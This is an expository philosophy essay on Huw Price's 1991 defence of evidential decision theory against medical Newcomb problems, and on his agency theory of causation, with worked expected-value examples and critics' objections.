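# Huw Price's "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" and evidential decision theory

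## What problem was Price trying to solve?

Huw Price's "Agency and Probabilistic Causality", published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1991, addresses a problem shared by two debates. Philosophers of rational choice were arguing over whether to judge an act by what it would bring about or by what it would lead you to expect. Philosophers of causation were arguing over whether a cause is fundamentally something that makes its effect more probable. By the 1980s, both debates had run into the problem of spurious correlations, which are statistical links between two events where the first does not cause the second, for example because both have a common cause. Price thought the same solution would work in both debates.

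### Two formulas for choosing

The problem starts with conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is P(A & B) divided by P(B), which is the share of cases where B holds in which A holds too. Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, used a table of 818 people from a 1915 study of cholera as an illustration. Of the 818, 749 escaped the disease, or about 92%. Of the 279 who had been inoculated, 276 escaped, so the probability of escaping given inoculation was about 99%. That probability is the same whether the inoculation protected people or healthier people came forward for it.

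Decision theorists need something like conditional probability because acts change the odds. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Schwarz, describes a student who reasons that she shouldn't study because, whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have had more fun if she doesn't. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Not studying looks better whether she passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Weighted by those probabilities, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

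Evidential decision theory (EDT) is this method made general. It is the rule to choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome, using ordinary conditional probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(O|A) × V(O & A)

In evidential decision theory, you evaluate an act A by considering each of its possible outcomes. For each outcome O, you multiply the probability of O given A by the value of doing A and getting O, then add up the results. Richard Jeffrey worked out the theory in 1965. Much of its appeal was that it doesn't mention causes, and philosophers have never agreed on what causes are.

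Conditional probabilities measure evidence, though, and an act can be evidence for something that it does nothing to bring about. Hence the rival rule, causal decision theory (CDT), which is to choose the act you expect to bring about the best outcome, ignoring what the act merely indicates. It comes in several versions. The one below is David Lewis's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it:

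U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(K & A)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about causally depend on what you do. The weight on each hypothesis is its unconditional probability, so it is the same for every act you evaluate. Suppose the student is 70% confident that she will pass only if she studies, 20% confident that she will pass regardless and 10% confident that she will fail regardless. The sums again come to 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The two rules give the same result when acts are correlated with outcomes only because they cause them.

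### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they differ, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. In Price's version, in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), God makes the offer and Satan is the predictor, who is right about 99% of the time. The percentages below are the probability of each state of the opaque box given your act.

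| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 (1%) | $1,000,000 (99%) |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 (99%) | $1,001,000 (1%) |

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

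For CDT, let p be your probability that the million is in the box. Your choice can't affect whether it's there, so p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. So two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is.

Each camp finds its own answer obvious. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that one-boxers get rich only because the million was already in their box, and that a friend who could see inside it would always tell you to take both. Robert Stalnaker, whose 1972 letter to Lewis contained an early version of CDT, conceded that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. But that person has nothing to regret, because choosing otherwise would have, in Stalnaker's (1980) words, "changed only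 the fair betting odds, not the facts". Lewis, a firm two-boxer, called the dispute a standoff.

### Why the medical cases did the damage

Disagreement over Newcomb's problem does not refute EDT, because someone who thinks one-boxing is right can accept its answer and even count that answer in EDT's favour. Critics had a stronger case in medical Newcomb problems, in which an act is a harmless symptom of a condition that also causes an illness.

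The standard example comes from the tobacco industry. When the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, the companies suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Suppose you believe them. In Schwarz's version, smoking without cancer is worth 1 to you, neither smoking nor cancer 0, both together −9, and cancer without the pleasure of smoking −10. Because smokers are more likely to have the gene, your probability of cancer is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. EDT's formula makes smoking worth −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so according to EDT you should give up. If the conditional probabilities stay the same, the result is the same whether smoking causes cancer or is merely correlated with it.

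You should smoke according to CDT's formula, because smoking gets you −9 instead of −10 if you will get cancer, and 1 instead of 0 if you won't.

This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the gene in place of the predictor's guess, but people are surer of the answer. It involves an ordinary common cause instead of an uncanny predictor, and hardly anyone thinks that a person who accepts the gene story should give up a harmless pleasure when doing so does nothing to prevent the disease. Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, likewise finds that medical cases "allow for a more confident verdict" than Nozick's. He uses one of Price's own examples, about a chocolate lover with migraines.

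Lewis (1988) gave the complaint its best-known form in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981. He wrote that the noncausal theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". V(A) measures how glad you would be to learn that you were going to do A, so maximising it means arranging to receive good news. A smoker who quits because of the gene story gives herself better grounds for optimism about her genes without changing them.

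A defender of EDT could accept the advice to quit, which few wanted to do, or deny that EDT gives that advice. Price did the latter, arguing that a person who is actually deliberating would not have those conditional probabilities.

### The same trouble in the theory of causation

Meanwhile, philosophers were trying to use conditional probability to explain what causation is. A tradition going back to David Hume held that causes are invariably followed by their effects. But smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. A probabilistic theory of causation therefore sets a weaker condition. A cause is, roughly, an event that raises the probability of its effect, so that P(E|C) is greater than P(E) or, equivalently, greater than P(E|not-C). In one of the main versions, published by Patrick Suppes in 1970, an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one is a "prima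 facie cause" of it. For example, inoculation was a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

The phrase "prima facie" allows for cases like the barometer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes it, a drop in atmospheric pressure makes the mercury fall and also brings on a storm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure drops on one day in five. On those days the mercury falls 95% of the time and a storm follows 70% of the time. On other days each happens 5% of the time. Suppose also that, given the pressure, the two are independent. Then storms come on 18% of all days, but on about 59% of the days when the mercury falls. The falling mercury more than triples the probability of a storm and happens first, but it doesn't cause the storm. Propping up the mercury to keep the weather fair would be another case of managing the news, because it wouldn't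 prevent the storm.

Suppes's remedy was to take earlier events into account. On days when the pressure has dropped, a storm has a 70% chance whether or not the mercury falls, and the barometer makes no difference on the other days either. He defined a prima facie cause as spurious when the events before it can be divided up so that, within every division, it adds nothing to the probability of the effect. This works well for barometers, but it is hard to say which earlier events you may use to make the divisions. Suppes noted that you can make any prima facie cause look spurious by choosing suitably artificial events after the fact, and he suggested restricting the definition to a given set of concepts.

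### Cartwright's argument

Nancy Cartwright thought that the choice of divisions already depended on causal facts. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders lived longer, on average, than people insured by commercial companies, but that it wouldn't be true to say that you would live longer if you bought a policy. So "laws of association", which record how often things go together, link the policy with a long life, yet buying it is not an effective way to live longer, whereas giving up smoking is. Cartwright held that this difference between effective and ineffective strategies is an objective fact, and that it rests on "the causal laws of our universe, and on nothing weaker".

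Her argument for "nothing weaker" relies on how easily correlations reverse. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it even more powerfully, and smokers tend to exercise. Then smokers as a whole may have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though smoking makes heart disease more likely both among people who exercise and among people who don't. The harm shows up only when the two groups are examined separately. But not every way of dividing people is legitimate. Her other example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected at a higher overall rate. The disparity largely vanished when statisticians compared applicants department by department, because women applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. This gave the university some defence, since applying to such a department is the kind of thing that causes rejection. The university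 would have had no defence if the disparity had vanished only when applicants were sorted by roller skating ability, which, so far as anyone knows, has no effect on admission.

So the right factors to hold fixed are all the other causes of the effect and nothing else. Cartwright's test for whether a strategy S is effective for a goal G is accordingly

Σ P(G|S & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G|K) × P(K)

where each K is now one possible arrangement of the other causal factors. Take the expression on the left, with its unconditional weights P(K), and put it beside CDT's formula: it is the same device. She remarked herself that it matched the one Brian Skyrms had proposed for Newcomb's problem, and she cited Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two founders of CDT, for the point that spurious correlations are no grounds for action. Ismael and Price (2006), in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, say outright that her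 argument "parallels a popular conclusion about decision theory", namely that EDT goes wrong where there are spurious correlations and that rational choice has to track causes.

Suppes doubted that anyone can know when all the other causes have been held fixed, or even that the idea is well defined. For most research outside the laboratory, he was surely right about the first point. But his objection concerns how to apply her test, and it doesn't supply a way to pick out the right factors without already knowing some causes, which a theory meant to explain causation by probability needed. Later critics have pointed to the same weakness. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, argues that the probabilistic theorists relied on probability-raising because they had no adequate account of confounding, the distortion that a common cause introduces.

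### What Price proposed

Decision theory mattered to Price for more than its advice to smokers. If CDT's supporters are right, an agent needs beliefs about causes before she can tell a good strategy from a bad one, so it would be circular to explain causes in terms of good strategies. But if EDT can be made to give sensible advice in the medical cases with no causal beliefs among its premises, causes can be explained that way without circularity.

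Price had already argued for EDT in *Against causal decision theory* (*Synthese*, 1986). In the abstract of the 1991 paper, he observes that spurious correlations have long troubled probabilistic accounts of causality and that the case for CDT also depends on them. He says that EDT now has several strong defences, and that he will present the one he thinks best and apply it to causation. He thinks a probabilistic theory can avoid spurious causes, provided that it appeals to agency and to effective strategy. Cartwright had used the notion of effective strategy to argue that probabilities are not enough.

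## Why does Price think EDT gives the right advice in medical cases?

Price's 1991 paper has its own medical case, about Coco, a chocolate lover who suffers from migraines. In the example, researchers have discovered that a pre-migraine state causes migraines and makes people eat chocolate, and that chocolate doesn't cause migraines. In the passage that *Egan and Agents* quotes, Price calls this good news for Coco, because "there is no point in giving up chocolate".

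Dohrn puts numbers on the case. A migraine is worth −100 to Coco and the pleasure of chocolate 1. The state always leads to a migraine, and nothing else does. Its probability is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he doesn't. EDT's formula then gives:

Eating: 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1 = −89

Abstaining: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

So Coco should apparently go without. But suppose the probability of the state is the same for both acts, and call it q. Eating is then worth 1 − 100q and abstaining −100q, so eating is better by 1 whatever q is. (Dohrn uses 0.55, which gives −54 against −55.)

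Because a migraine is a hundred times as bad as chocolate is good, abstaining comes out ahead whenever the two probabilities differ by more than one percentage point, which is far less than the gap between 0.9 and 0.2. So Price has to eliminate nearly all of the link between eating and migraine, not just show that it is weaker than it looks.

### Which statistics apply to Coco

Price starts from a rule he had relied on in 1986, that you should judge how probable something is using all the relevant evidence you have. If you know that a patient is 30, you shouldn't estimate her risk of a heart attack from the rate for people of all ages.

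The figure of 0.2 covers everyone who goes without chocolate, and most of them just don't want any. Coco knows that he does, and that if he goes without, it will be because eating it would be bad news. According to Price, this reason supplies "an alternative causal explanation of his decision to decline", one that doesn't involve the pre-migraine state. Other people's abstaining is evidence that they aren't in the state because not being in it helps to explain why they abstain, but it wouldn't explain why Coco abstains. He needs the probability of the state given that he abstains in order to avoid bad news, and nobody has told him what that is.

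The overall probability of 0.2 can be a poor guide to the probability for people like Coco, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people go without chocolate one evening and 200 of them are in the pre-migraine state. Of the 1,000, 990 had no craving, and 191 of those are in the state. The other ten wanted chocolate and declined for Coco's reason, and nine of them are in the state, a rate of 90%. If none of the ten had been in the state, the overall rate would still have been about 19%.

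Price made a similar point twenty years later. Frank Arntzenius had devised an example in which people who follow EDT predictably do worse than people who follow CDT. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) objected, among other things, that Arntzenius had averaged the returns over "an inappropriate population of acts".

### Unknown or independent?

Coco could draw either of two conclusions from this. One is that he doesn't know the probability he needs, so he should leave the pre-migraine state out of his calculation, as he does with everything else he doesn't know about. He then has only to consider that eating brings pleasure and abstaining doesn't. Dohrn reads Price this way, citing the 1986 paper. The other is that, for Coco as he deliberates, the state is equally probable whether he eats or not. Price took this stronger view in 2011, writing that an agent in the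 smoking-gene case who treats her choice as evidence about her genes is making "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision".

The point about populations supports only the weaker conclusion, which isn't enough to show that Coco should eat the chocolate. Suppose he keeps the probability of 0.9 for eating and has no idea what probability to use for abstaining. Eating has the higher expected value only if the missing probability is above 0.89. Dohrn thinks a sensible guess would lie between 0.2 and 0.9, and the midpoint gives abstaining an expected value of −55, compared with −89 for eating. Leaving the state out in effect assumes that the missing probability is also 0.9, and ignorance is no reason to assume that.

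Dohrn also points out that the argument is lopsided, because avoiding bad news is a reason to abstain but never a reason to eat. If Coco eats, it is because he wants chocolate, and the state is a likely reason he wants it. So the 0.9 figure still seems to hold.

This objection is weaker than it looks if Coco has a probability for each of his own acts. His overall probability for the state is then a weighted average of its probability given eating and its probability given abstaining. If abstaining wouldn't change the overall probability, eating wouldn't either, so he can't hold that only eating would give him evidence about the state.

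Abstaining for this reason would teach Coco nothing only if people in the state were just as likely as others to abstain for it. But the state can affect whether he acts on his reason, even though the reason doesn't mention the state. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the people who want chocolate and worry about what eating it would indicate are in the state. The state makes their craving a little stronger, so 50% of them abstain, compared with 60% of those who aren't in it. Then the probability of being in the state is about 77% given abstaining and 83% given eating. That six-point gap is far more than is needed for EDT to recommend abstaining.

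Price has a further premise that would rule this out. He thinks Coco can't make a genuine decision while believing that his eating and the state are correlated whatever his reasons for eating or not eating. To deliberate, Coco has to assume that "it is up to him whether he eats", and that his choice will depend on his beliefs and desires in the usual way. This assumption covers both eating and abstaining, and it would make the state independent of the act for Coco instead of leaving him with an unknown number.

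Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, connects Price's paper with a thesis of Frank Ramsey's. Ramsey held that, for the person making it, a present choice is irrelevant to any past event. Other people can treat the choice as a sign of the past, and so can the person who made it, later. Coco's doctor can infer from seeing him unwrap a bar that a migraine is on the way, but Coco can't infer this from his choice while he is still making up his mind.

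That relies heavily on freedom. Phyllis McKay, in *Freedom, Fiction and Evidential Decision Theory* (2007), rejects both Price's defence and Christopher Hitchcock's, and concludes that causation remains essential to understanding how agents choose means to ends. Price's premise may itself assume something about causation, since "it is up to him" sounds very like "nothing else is causing it". A simpler difficulty is that Coco's choice can depend on his desires in the usual way and still be a sign of the state, because the state causes those desires. As Dohrn says, the state makes chocolate more enjoyable and so gives Coco a good reason to eat it.

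### The tickle defence

Price argues that the agent's reason for acting breaks the evidential link between the act and the medical condition. The more obvious answer is the tickle defence, which relies on what the agent can tell about herself before she acts. If Coco already knows his own desires and beliefs, his act gives him no further bad news, so EDT agrees with CDT. In 2011 Price listed his 1986 and 1991 papers among versions of the tickle defence, whereas Huttegger calls the 1991 paper "a quite different approach".

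Ellery Eells gave the defence its best-known form in the early 1980s, and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets it out for the smoking gene. Let C be having the gene and A the act of smoking. Eells assumed that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of those. Once T is given, the gene makes no further difference to what she does:

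P(A|T & C) = P(A|T & not-C)

If she knows T for certain, it can be omitted from the conditional probabilities, so P(A|C) = P(A|not-C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C|A) = P(C|not-A), and smoking is no longer evidence of the gene.

In Coco's case, T includes his craving. Suppose noticing it raises his probability for the state to 0.85. Eating is then worth −84 and abstaining −85. He already has the bad news, so he may as well eat the chocolate. Richard Jeffrey gave a version of this argument that doesn't mention common causes. He argued that people act on the probabilities they hold at the end of deliberation, when they already know roughly what they will do.

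Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get them there. In his model, you become more confident that you will perform an act as long as it looks like the better one, and the two conditional probabilities converge as you approach certainty about what you'll do. Skyrms had Newcomb's problem in mind, but the same thing happens to Coco. He starts out undecided, with the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.2, and leans towards abstaining. The gap between the probabilities shrinks as he becomes surer, and when it reaches one percentage point, the two acts look equally good and he stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap equals 2.8 × p × (1 − p), where p is his probability of eating. Then he stops at a p of about 0.4%, nearly certain that he'll abstain but not fully decided. He would end up eating only if he had started out more than 99.6% sure that he would.

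Huttegger replies that this agent stops too soon. The acts look equally good to her, but her two conditional probabilities still differ, so she could still learn something by thinking about her own inclinations. In his model, these probabilities keep converging even when neither act looks better. Coco would lean towards abstaining at first, then against it once the gap between the probabilities fell below one point. In Newcomb's problem, this kind of deliberation ends in taking both boxes, as CDT recommends.

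Huttegger expects the probabilities to converge for agents whose choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse, but not for someone who suspects that hidden factors influence her. Khan finds a further limit in Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Each city therefore looks worse as soon as you lean towards it. In this problem, whether EDT ends up agreeing with CDT depends on exactly how the probabilities converge.

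Lewis had conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Price replies with a point from Paul Horwich, that an act can be correct given someone's beliefs even if those beliefs are irrational. If a smoker gives up because she has misread the statistics, the fault lies in her beliefs and not in EDT. This is a fair answer for misread statistics, but a person who doesn't know her own desires may not be misreading anything.

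Schwarz constructs such a case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a 2014 book by Arif Ahmed. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if you don't smoke, you almost certainly lack it. According to EDT, you should therefore not smoke, even though not smoking won't protect you from cancer.

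Price's argument doesn't help in this case. Only someone without the gene would give up smoking to avoid bad news about cancer, so having that reason is evidence about the gene. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. It does have a weakness, because if you notice that you are willing to give up smoking for this reason, you learn that you don't have the gene and may as well smoke.

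### Does Coco ever make up his mind?

Ahmed objected in 2005 that Price's probabilities make the agent oscillate endlessly. For example, Coco might lean towards abstaining to avoid bad news, notice his reason, realise that abstaining for that reason wouldn't be good news, and decide to eat. He then no longer has the reason that set him apart from other people who abstain, so the figure of 0.2 seems to apply to him again, abstaining looks attractive, and the cycle repeats. Dohrn describes a similar cycle for agents who treat their own leanings as evidence, and he finds it implausible because most people are quite sure that Coco should eat.

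The cycle depends on the 0.2 figure returning, and it shouldn't, because Coco still wants the chocolate. Whatever reason he might have for declining, it won't be the lack of appetite that explains why most people abstain, and under the rule about total evidence he must take that into account. Price's premise about freedom also applies for as long as Coco is deliberating. So the objection counts against an argument based entirely on a passing motive, but not against one based on the nature of deliberation.

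Ahmed later came close to Price's position on these cases. Schwarz reports that Ahmed's 2014 book endorses the tickle defence and adds an argument for people who lack full knowledge of their desires. Suppose smoking is worse news than not smoking, and you know that if you refrain it will be for that reason. Then by refraining you learn only that you respond to bad news, which has no bearing on whether you have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the supposition. This is very nearly Price's 1991 argument, and it has the same weakness, which is that it fails if the gene affects how readily people respond to bad news.

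### The psychopath button

The hardest case for Price to handle is one Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it would be irrational to press it, and so did most of the philosophers Dohrn informally polled, who had no special training in decision theory.

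A simplified version of Dohrn's numbers makes Paul's own death worth −100, a world rid of psychopaths 20, and leaving things alone 0. If Paul is 90% likely to be a psychopath given that he presses, then according to EDT pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88, and he shouldn't. CDT uses his probability before he acts. If that is 5%, pressing is worth 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 20 = 14, and he should. (The probability has to be below about 17% for CDT to recommend pressing. Dohrn's own figure of 25% is too high.)

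In this case EDT seems to give the right advice as it stands, and the wrong advice if Price's argument is applied. Paul leaves the button alone to avoid the news that he is a psychopath. If Coco should disregard the link between eating and the pre-migraine state, then Paul should disregard the link between pressing and being a psychopath, and so he should press the button.

Dohrn's solution is to apply Price's argument only to abstaining. Paul still thinks he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses. He doesn't know how likely he is to be one if he refrains for this reason, but he doesn't need to, because nobody dies if he doesn't press. This works for Paul but not for Coco, for whom the missing probability matters a great deal. To get the result that Coco should eat, Dohrn adds a rule that an agent who knows that neither act causally influences the state must give the state the same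 probability under both acts. Price can't adopt this rule because it reintroduces causal beliefs.

So Price needs the state to be independent of both acts in Coco's case, and he has no obvious reason to treat Paul differently. He could accept that Paul should press, as CDT implies. Or he could appeal to the tickle defence and say that an urge to press would give Paul evidence that he is a psychopath before he acted on it. With his probability of being a psychopath now above 17%, Paul would hold back. But holding back suggests that he isn't a psychopath, which makes pressing attractive again. Coco can escape this cycle because, once the state is independent of his act, eating is better by 1 however probable the state is. Paul's best act depends on how probable it is that he is a psychopath, which changes with his inclinations.

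## How does the argument become a theory of causation, and does it survive the objections?

Price argued in Coco's case that a deliberating agent's act gives her no evidence about the act's own past. If so, the probabilities that guide her choice can also be used to explain what a cause is, as Price did in the 1991 paper. The explicit definitions below come from *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), which he wrote with the philosopher Peter Menzies. According to their agency theory, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B.

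### From good means to causes

An agent probability, written P_A(B), is the probability of B supposing that an agent freely chooses to realise A. Menzies and Price specified that the agent realises A "ab initio", or from scratch, instead of waiting for it to come about in its usual way. A is an effective means to B when P_A(B) is greater than P_not-A(B).

EDT leads to this condition if the agent cares about nothing except B. Let B be worth b to her and its absence c, where b is greater than c, and let these values be the same whether or not A occurs. With agent probabilities, EDT's formula gives:

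V(A) = P_A(B) × b + (1 − P_A(B)) × c

V(not-A) = P_not-A(B) × b + (1 − P_not-A(B)) × c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

V(A) − V(not-A) = (b − c) × (P_A(B) − P_not-A(B))

Since b − c is positive, A is the better choice exactly when P_A(B) is greater than P_not-A(B). So you can find out whether A causes B by asking whether someone who wanted only B should choose A.

The agent has to want only B, because otherwise the value of A itself counts toward the expected utility. Chocolate is worth 1 to Coco, so he prefers eating it even if it makes no difference to his chance of avoiding a migraine. His preference doesn't show that chocolate prevents migraines. Conversely, suppose a pill raises the probability of a cure from 0.50 to 0.52, the cure is worth 100 and the pill's bad taste has a value of −5. Taking the pill is then worse by 3 than not taking it, although it does help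 to cure people.

### What a free choice does to a correlation

In the barometer example, falling mercury raises the probability of a storm from 18% to 59% for someone who just watches. It also raises the probability that the pressure has dropped from 20% to 83%.

Now suppose you control the mercury yourself, by sealing the barometer in a chamber and pumping air in or out, and you choose without regard to the weather. Whether you lower the mercury or keep it up, the pressure outside will have dropped on 20% of days, and storms will follow on 18%. Your choice makes the mercury probabilistically independent of its usual cause, the outside pressure, and of the storm, which is another effect of that pressure. But someone who could lower the pressure over the whole region would still see the mercury fall 95% of the time, compared with 5% if she kept the pressure up. So the drop in pressure causes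 the mercury to fall, and not the other way round, although in the ordinary statistics each makes the other more probable.

In *The practical arrow*, Price illustrates a point from the 1991 paper with an example about doughnuts. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain kind of doughnut. A man who hopes the woman he loves is a Berliner can be pleased to see her choose one. But it would make no sense for her to choose one in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up, because choosing for that reason would undermine the usual link between the choice and a Berlin childhood. If you raise a child in Berlin, however, the craving still tends to follow.

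In both examples, the choice gives an event a new causal history. Mercury normally falls because the pressure has dropped, but in your chamber it falls because you pumped the air out.

Menzies and Price disagreed about what kind of probability agent probabilities are. Price treats them as evidential, meaning that they are ordinary conditional probabilities for someone who knows that she is choosing, but Menzies did not. Price's larger argument depends on his reading, because EDT can use ordinary conditional probabilities as they stand. If agent probabilities were instead a special kind, someone would have to explain what makes them special, and the obvious answer is that they measure what the agent would cause.

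### Is the definition circular?

"Bringing about" sounds like another name for causing. Menzies and Price answered that people can learn what it means without already having the concept of a cause. You can teach a child "looks red" by showing her red things. Similarly, we have all achieved one thing by doing another from an early age, and this experience can teach us what "bringing about" means.

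That explains how someone could acquire the concept, but not what a world must contain for there to be causes in it. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) concedes that the theory would be circular if it were meant to answer that second question, as if "bricks had to be made from a special kind of brick". He would now give up defining causation and instead ask why creatures like us came to think and speak in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. Our ancestors had to be agents but didn't need to think of themselves as agents, so a theorist can describe their behaviour in causal terms without circularity.

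This removes the problem by making the theory less ambitious. An account of where causal talk comes from may be true and interesting, but it doesn't replace a test that separates real causes from spurious ones using only probabilities and choices.

The circularity is harder to avoid in the phrase "a new causal history". The natural reason to think the weather is independent of your pumping is that whatever makes the pressure drop doesn't also make you pump, which is a claim about causes. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, argue that deliberation can be described without any such claim, in terms of what an agent knows. Price writes that "control trumps a claim to knowledge", meaning that while you are deciding whether to pump, you can't treat your pumping as something you already know about.

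But not knowing what you will do doesn't make your action independent of the weather. Suppose the barometer's keeper tends to pump air out when her joints ache, and they ache when the pressure drops. She decides freely and doesn't know her decision in advance, yet the mercury she lowers is still a sign of a storm. If she notices the ache, she can allow for it, as in the tickle defence. If she doesn't notice it, the theory gives the wrong answer unless her choice doesn't count as free, and the obvious reason to say it isn't free is that the pressure influenced it. Price has to assume that an agent's choice is independent of the past from her own point of view, the same assumption that caused difficulty in Coco's case.

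### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The movement of continental plates causes earthquakes, but no agent can move a plate. Menzies and Price considered saying that an agent who could move plates would bring about earthquakes. They rejected this because the agent's involvement might alter or block the connection between the two. They argued instead that when people can use one event to bring about another, certain intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation make this possible. If the situation involving the plates and the earthquake shares those features with one that people can manipulate, we infer that the plate movement and the earthquake are causally related too.

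The philosopher of science James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the best-known rival account, objected that seismologists' small models can resemble the real thing and still mislead, because a process missing from the model may become important at the scale of a continent. A good model has the same causal processes at work, so the similarity that matters already seems to be causal.

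Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone believes that there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so everyone needs some principle for extending causal claims to such places. One such principle might be that moving a process elsewhere makes no difference to it. An agency theorist can use whatever principle Woodward uses.

This reply works for Price's later, more modest theory, but it doesn't save the original definition. Menzies and Price needed a non-causal similarity between the earthquake and the model, and they didn't show that there is one. Woodward can accept that a good model has to match the earthquake causally, because he never tried to define causation in non-causal terms.

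### The comparison with colour

Experiments are an excellent way to find out whether one thing causes another, so critics accused agency theorists of confusing the evidence for causation with causation itself. Menzies and Price pointed to a familiar theory of colour, on which an object is red just in case it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. On this theory, looking red is evidence that something is red, but it is also part of what "red" means. They thought causation was similarly a "secondary quality", which we have to explain by its relation to us, but through action instead of perception.

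The comparison with colour shows that the theory isn't a simple muddle, but it leaves open whether causation is more like colour or like temperature, which we detect with thermometers but don't define by them. Price now prefers to say that he isn't doing metaphysics, so he can't be confusing it with anything. He acknowledges that a critic may then accuse him of ignoring the question of what causation is.

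Menzies and Price used the same comparison to answer the worry that without people there would be no causes. Sunsets were red before anything could see them, because we apply our actual standard for "red" when we talk about the distant past. Likewise, we can say that one event caused another long before there were agents.

In 1993 Menzies and Price thought that agents with different powers would still recognise the same causal relations. The only exceptions would be creatures that can observe the world but not act on it, such as the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined. Price now thinks this was wrong. He imagines agents for whom time seems to run in the opposite direction, because they live in a region where thermodynamic processes run in reverse. They would disagree with us about which of two events was the cause. He compares this to the word "foreigner", which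 people on each side of a border apply to those on the other. Foreigners are real, and neither side is mistaken.

So the theory does make causation depend on agents in one respect, since which of two connected events counts as the cause depends on the agent's orientation in time.

### Why causes come before their effects

Hume defined causes as coming before their effects. Price and Weslake object that this doesn't explain why the difference between cause and effect matters to anyone. Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery drawn yesterday and haven't heard the result. If you could do something today that would guarantee you had won, you wouldn't care whether it counted as a "cause". A good account of causation should explain why there is no point in trying to do this.

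Their explanation is that people deliberate just before they act. If you find a silver medallion on a beach inscribed "CG 1753", the inscription is evidence that Captain Greybeard was lost there, unless you have just engraved it yourself. Because deliberation comes before the act, it disturbs the act's usual connections with earlier events but not with later ones. Price (1992), in *The Direction of Causation*, therefore describes causal asymmetry as "put in by hand". Agents take their actions to be statistically independent of everything except what they come to call the effects.

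Papineau (1993) replied to that paper in *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?* and reversed the order of explanation. He started from a statistical pattern called the fork asymmetry. Joint effects of a common cause are correlated, as falling mercury and storms are, and the correlation disappears once you take the cause into account. Joint causes of a common effect are usually not correlated. He argued that, given enough correlations among enough events, only one way of drawing the causal arrows will fit this pattern. On this view, the direction of causation is a fact about the world's statistics and would exist without any agents.

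Papineau explained agency by robustness. A correlation is useful for getting what you want only if it stays the same however you produce the first event. The mercury falls after 95% of pressure drops, whatever produced the drop. But the probability of a pressure drop given falling mercury goes down from 83% to 20% on days when you lower the mercury yourself. This is the same result as Price's, and it also relies on your pumping being independent of the weather. But Papineau thinks this independence follows from the world's overall statistics, while Price takes it from the agent's point of view.

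Nancy Cartwright objected that a correlation can change without disappearing, so a lack of robustness doesn't show that effects are useless for influencing their causes. Papineau suggested that a link whose strength depends on the background might not count as causal, because people making decisions need to know how much difference an act will make. That seems too strict, since a drug may help some patients more than others and still be a cause of their recovery.

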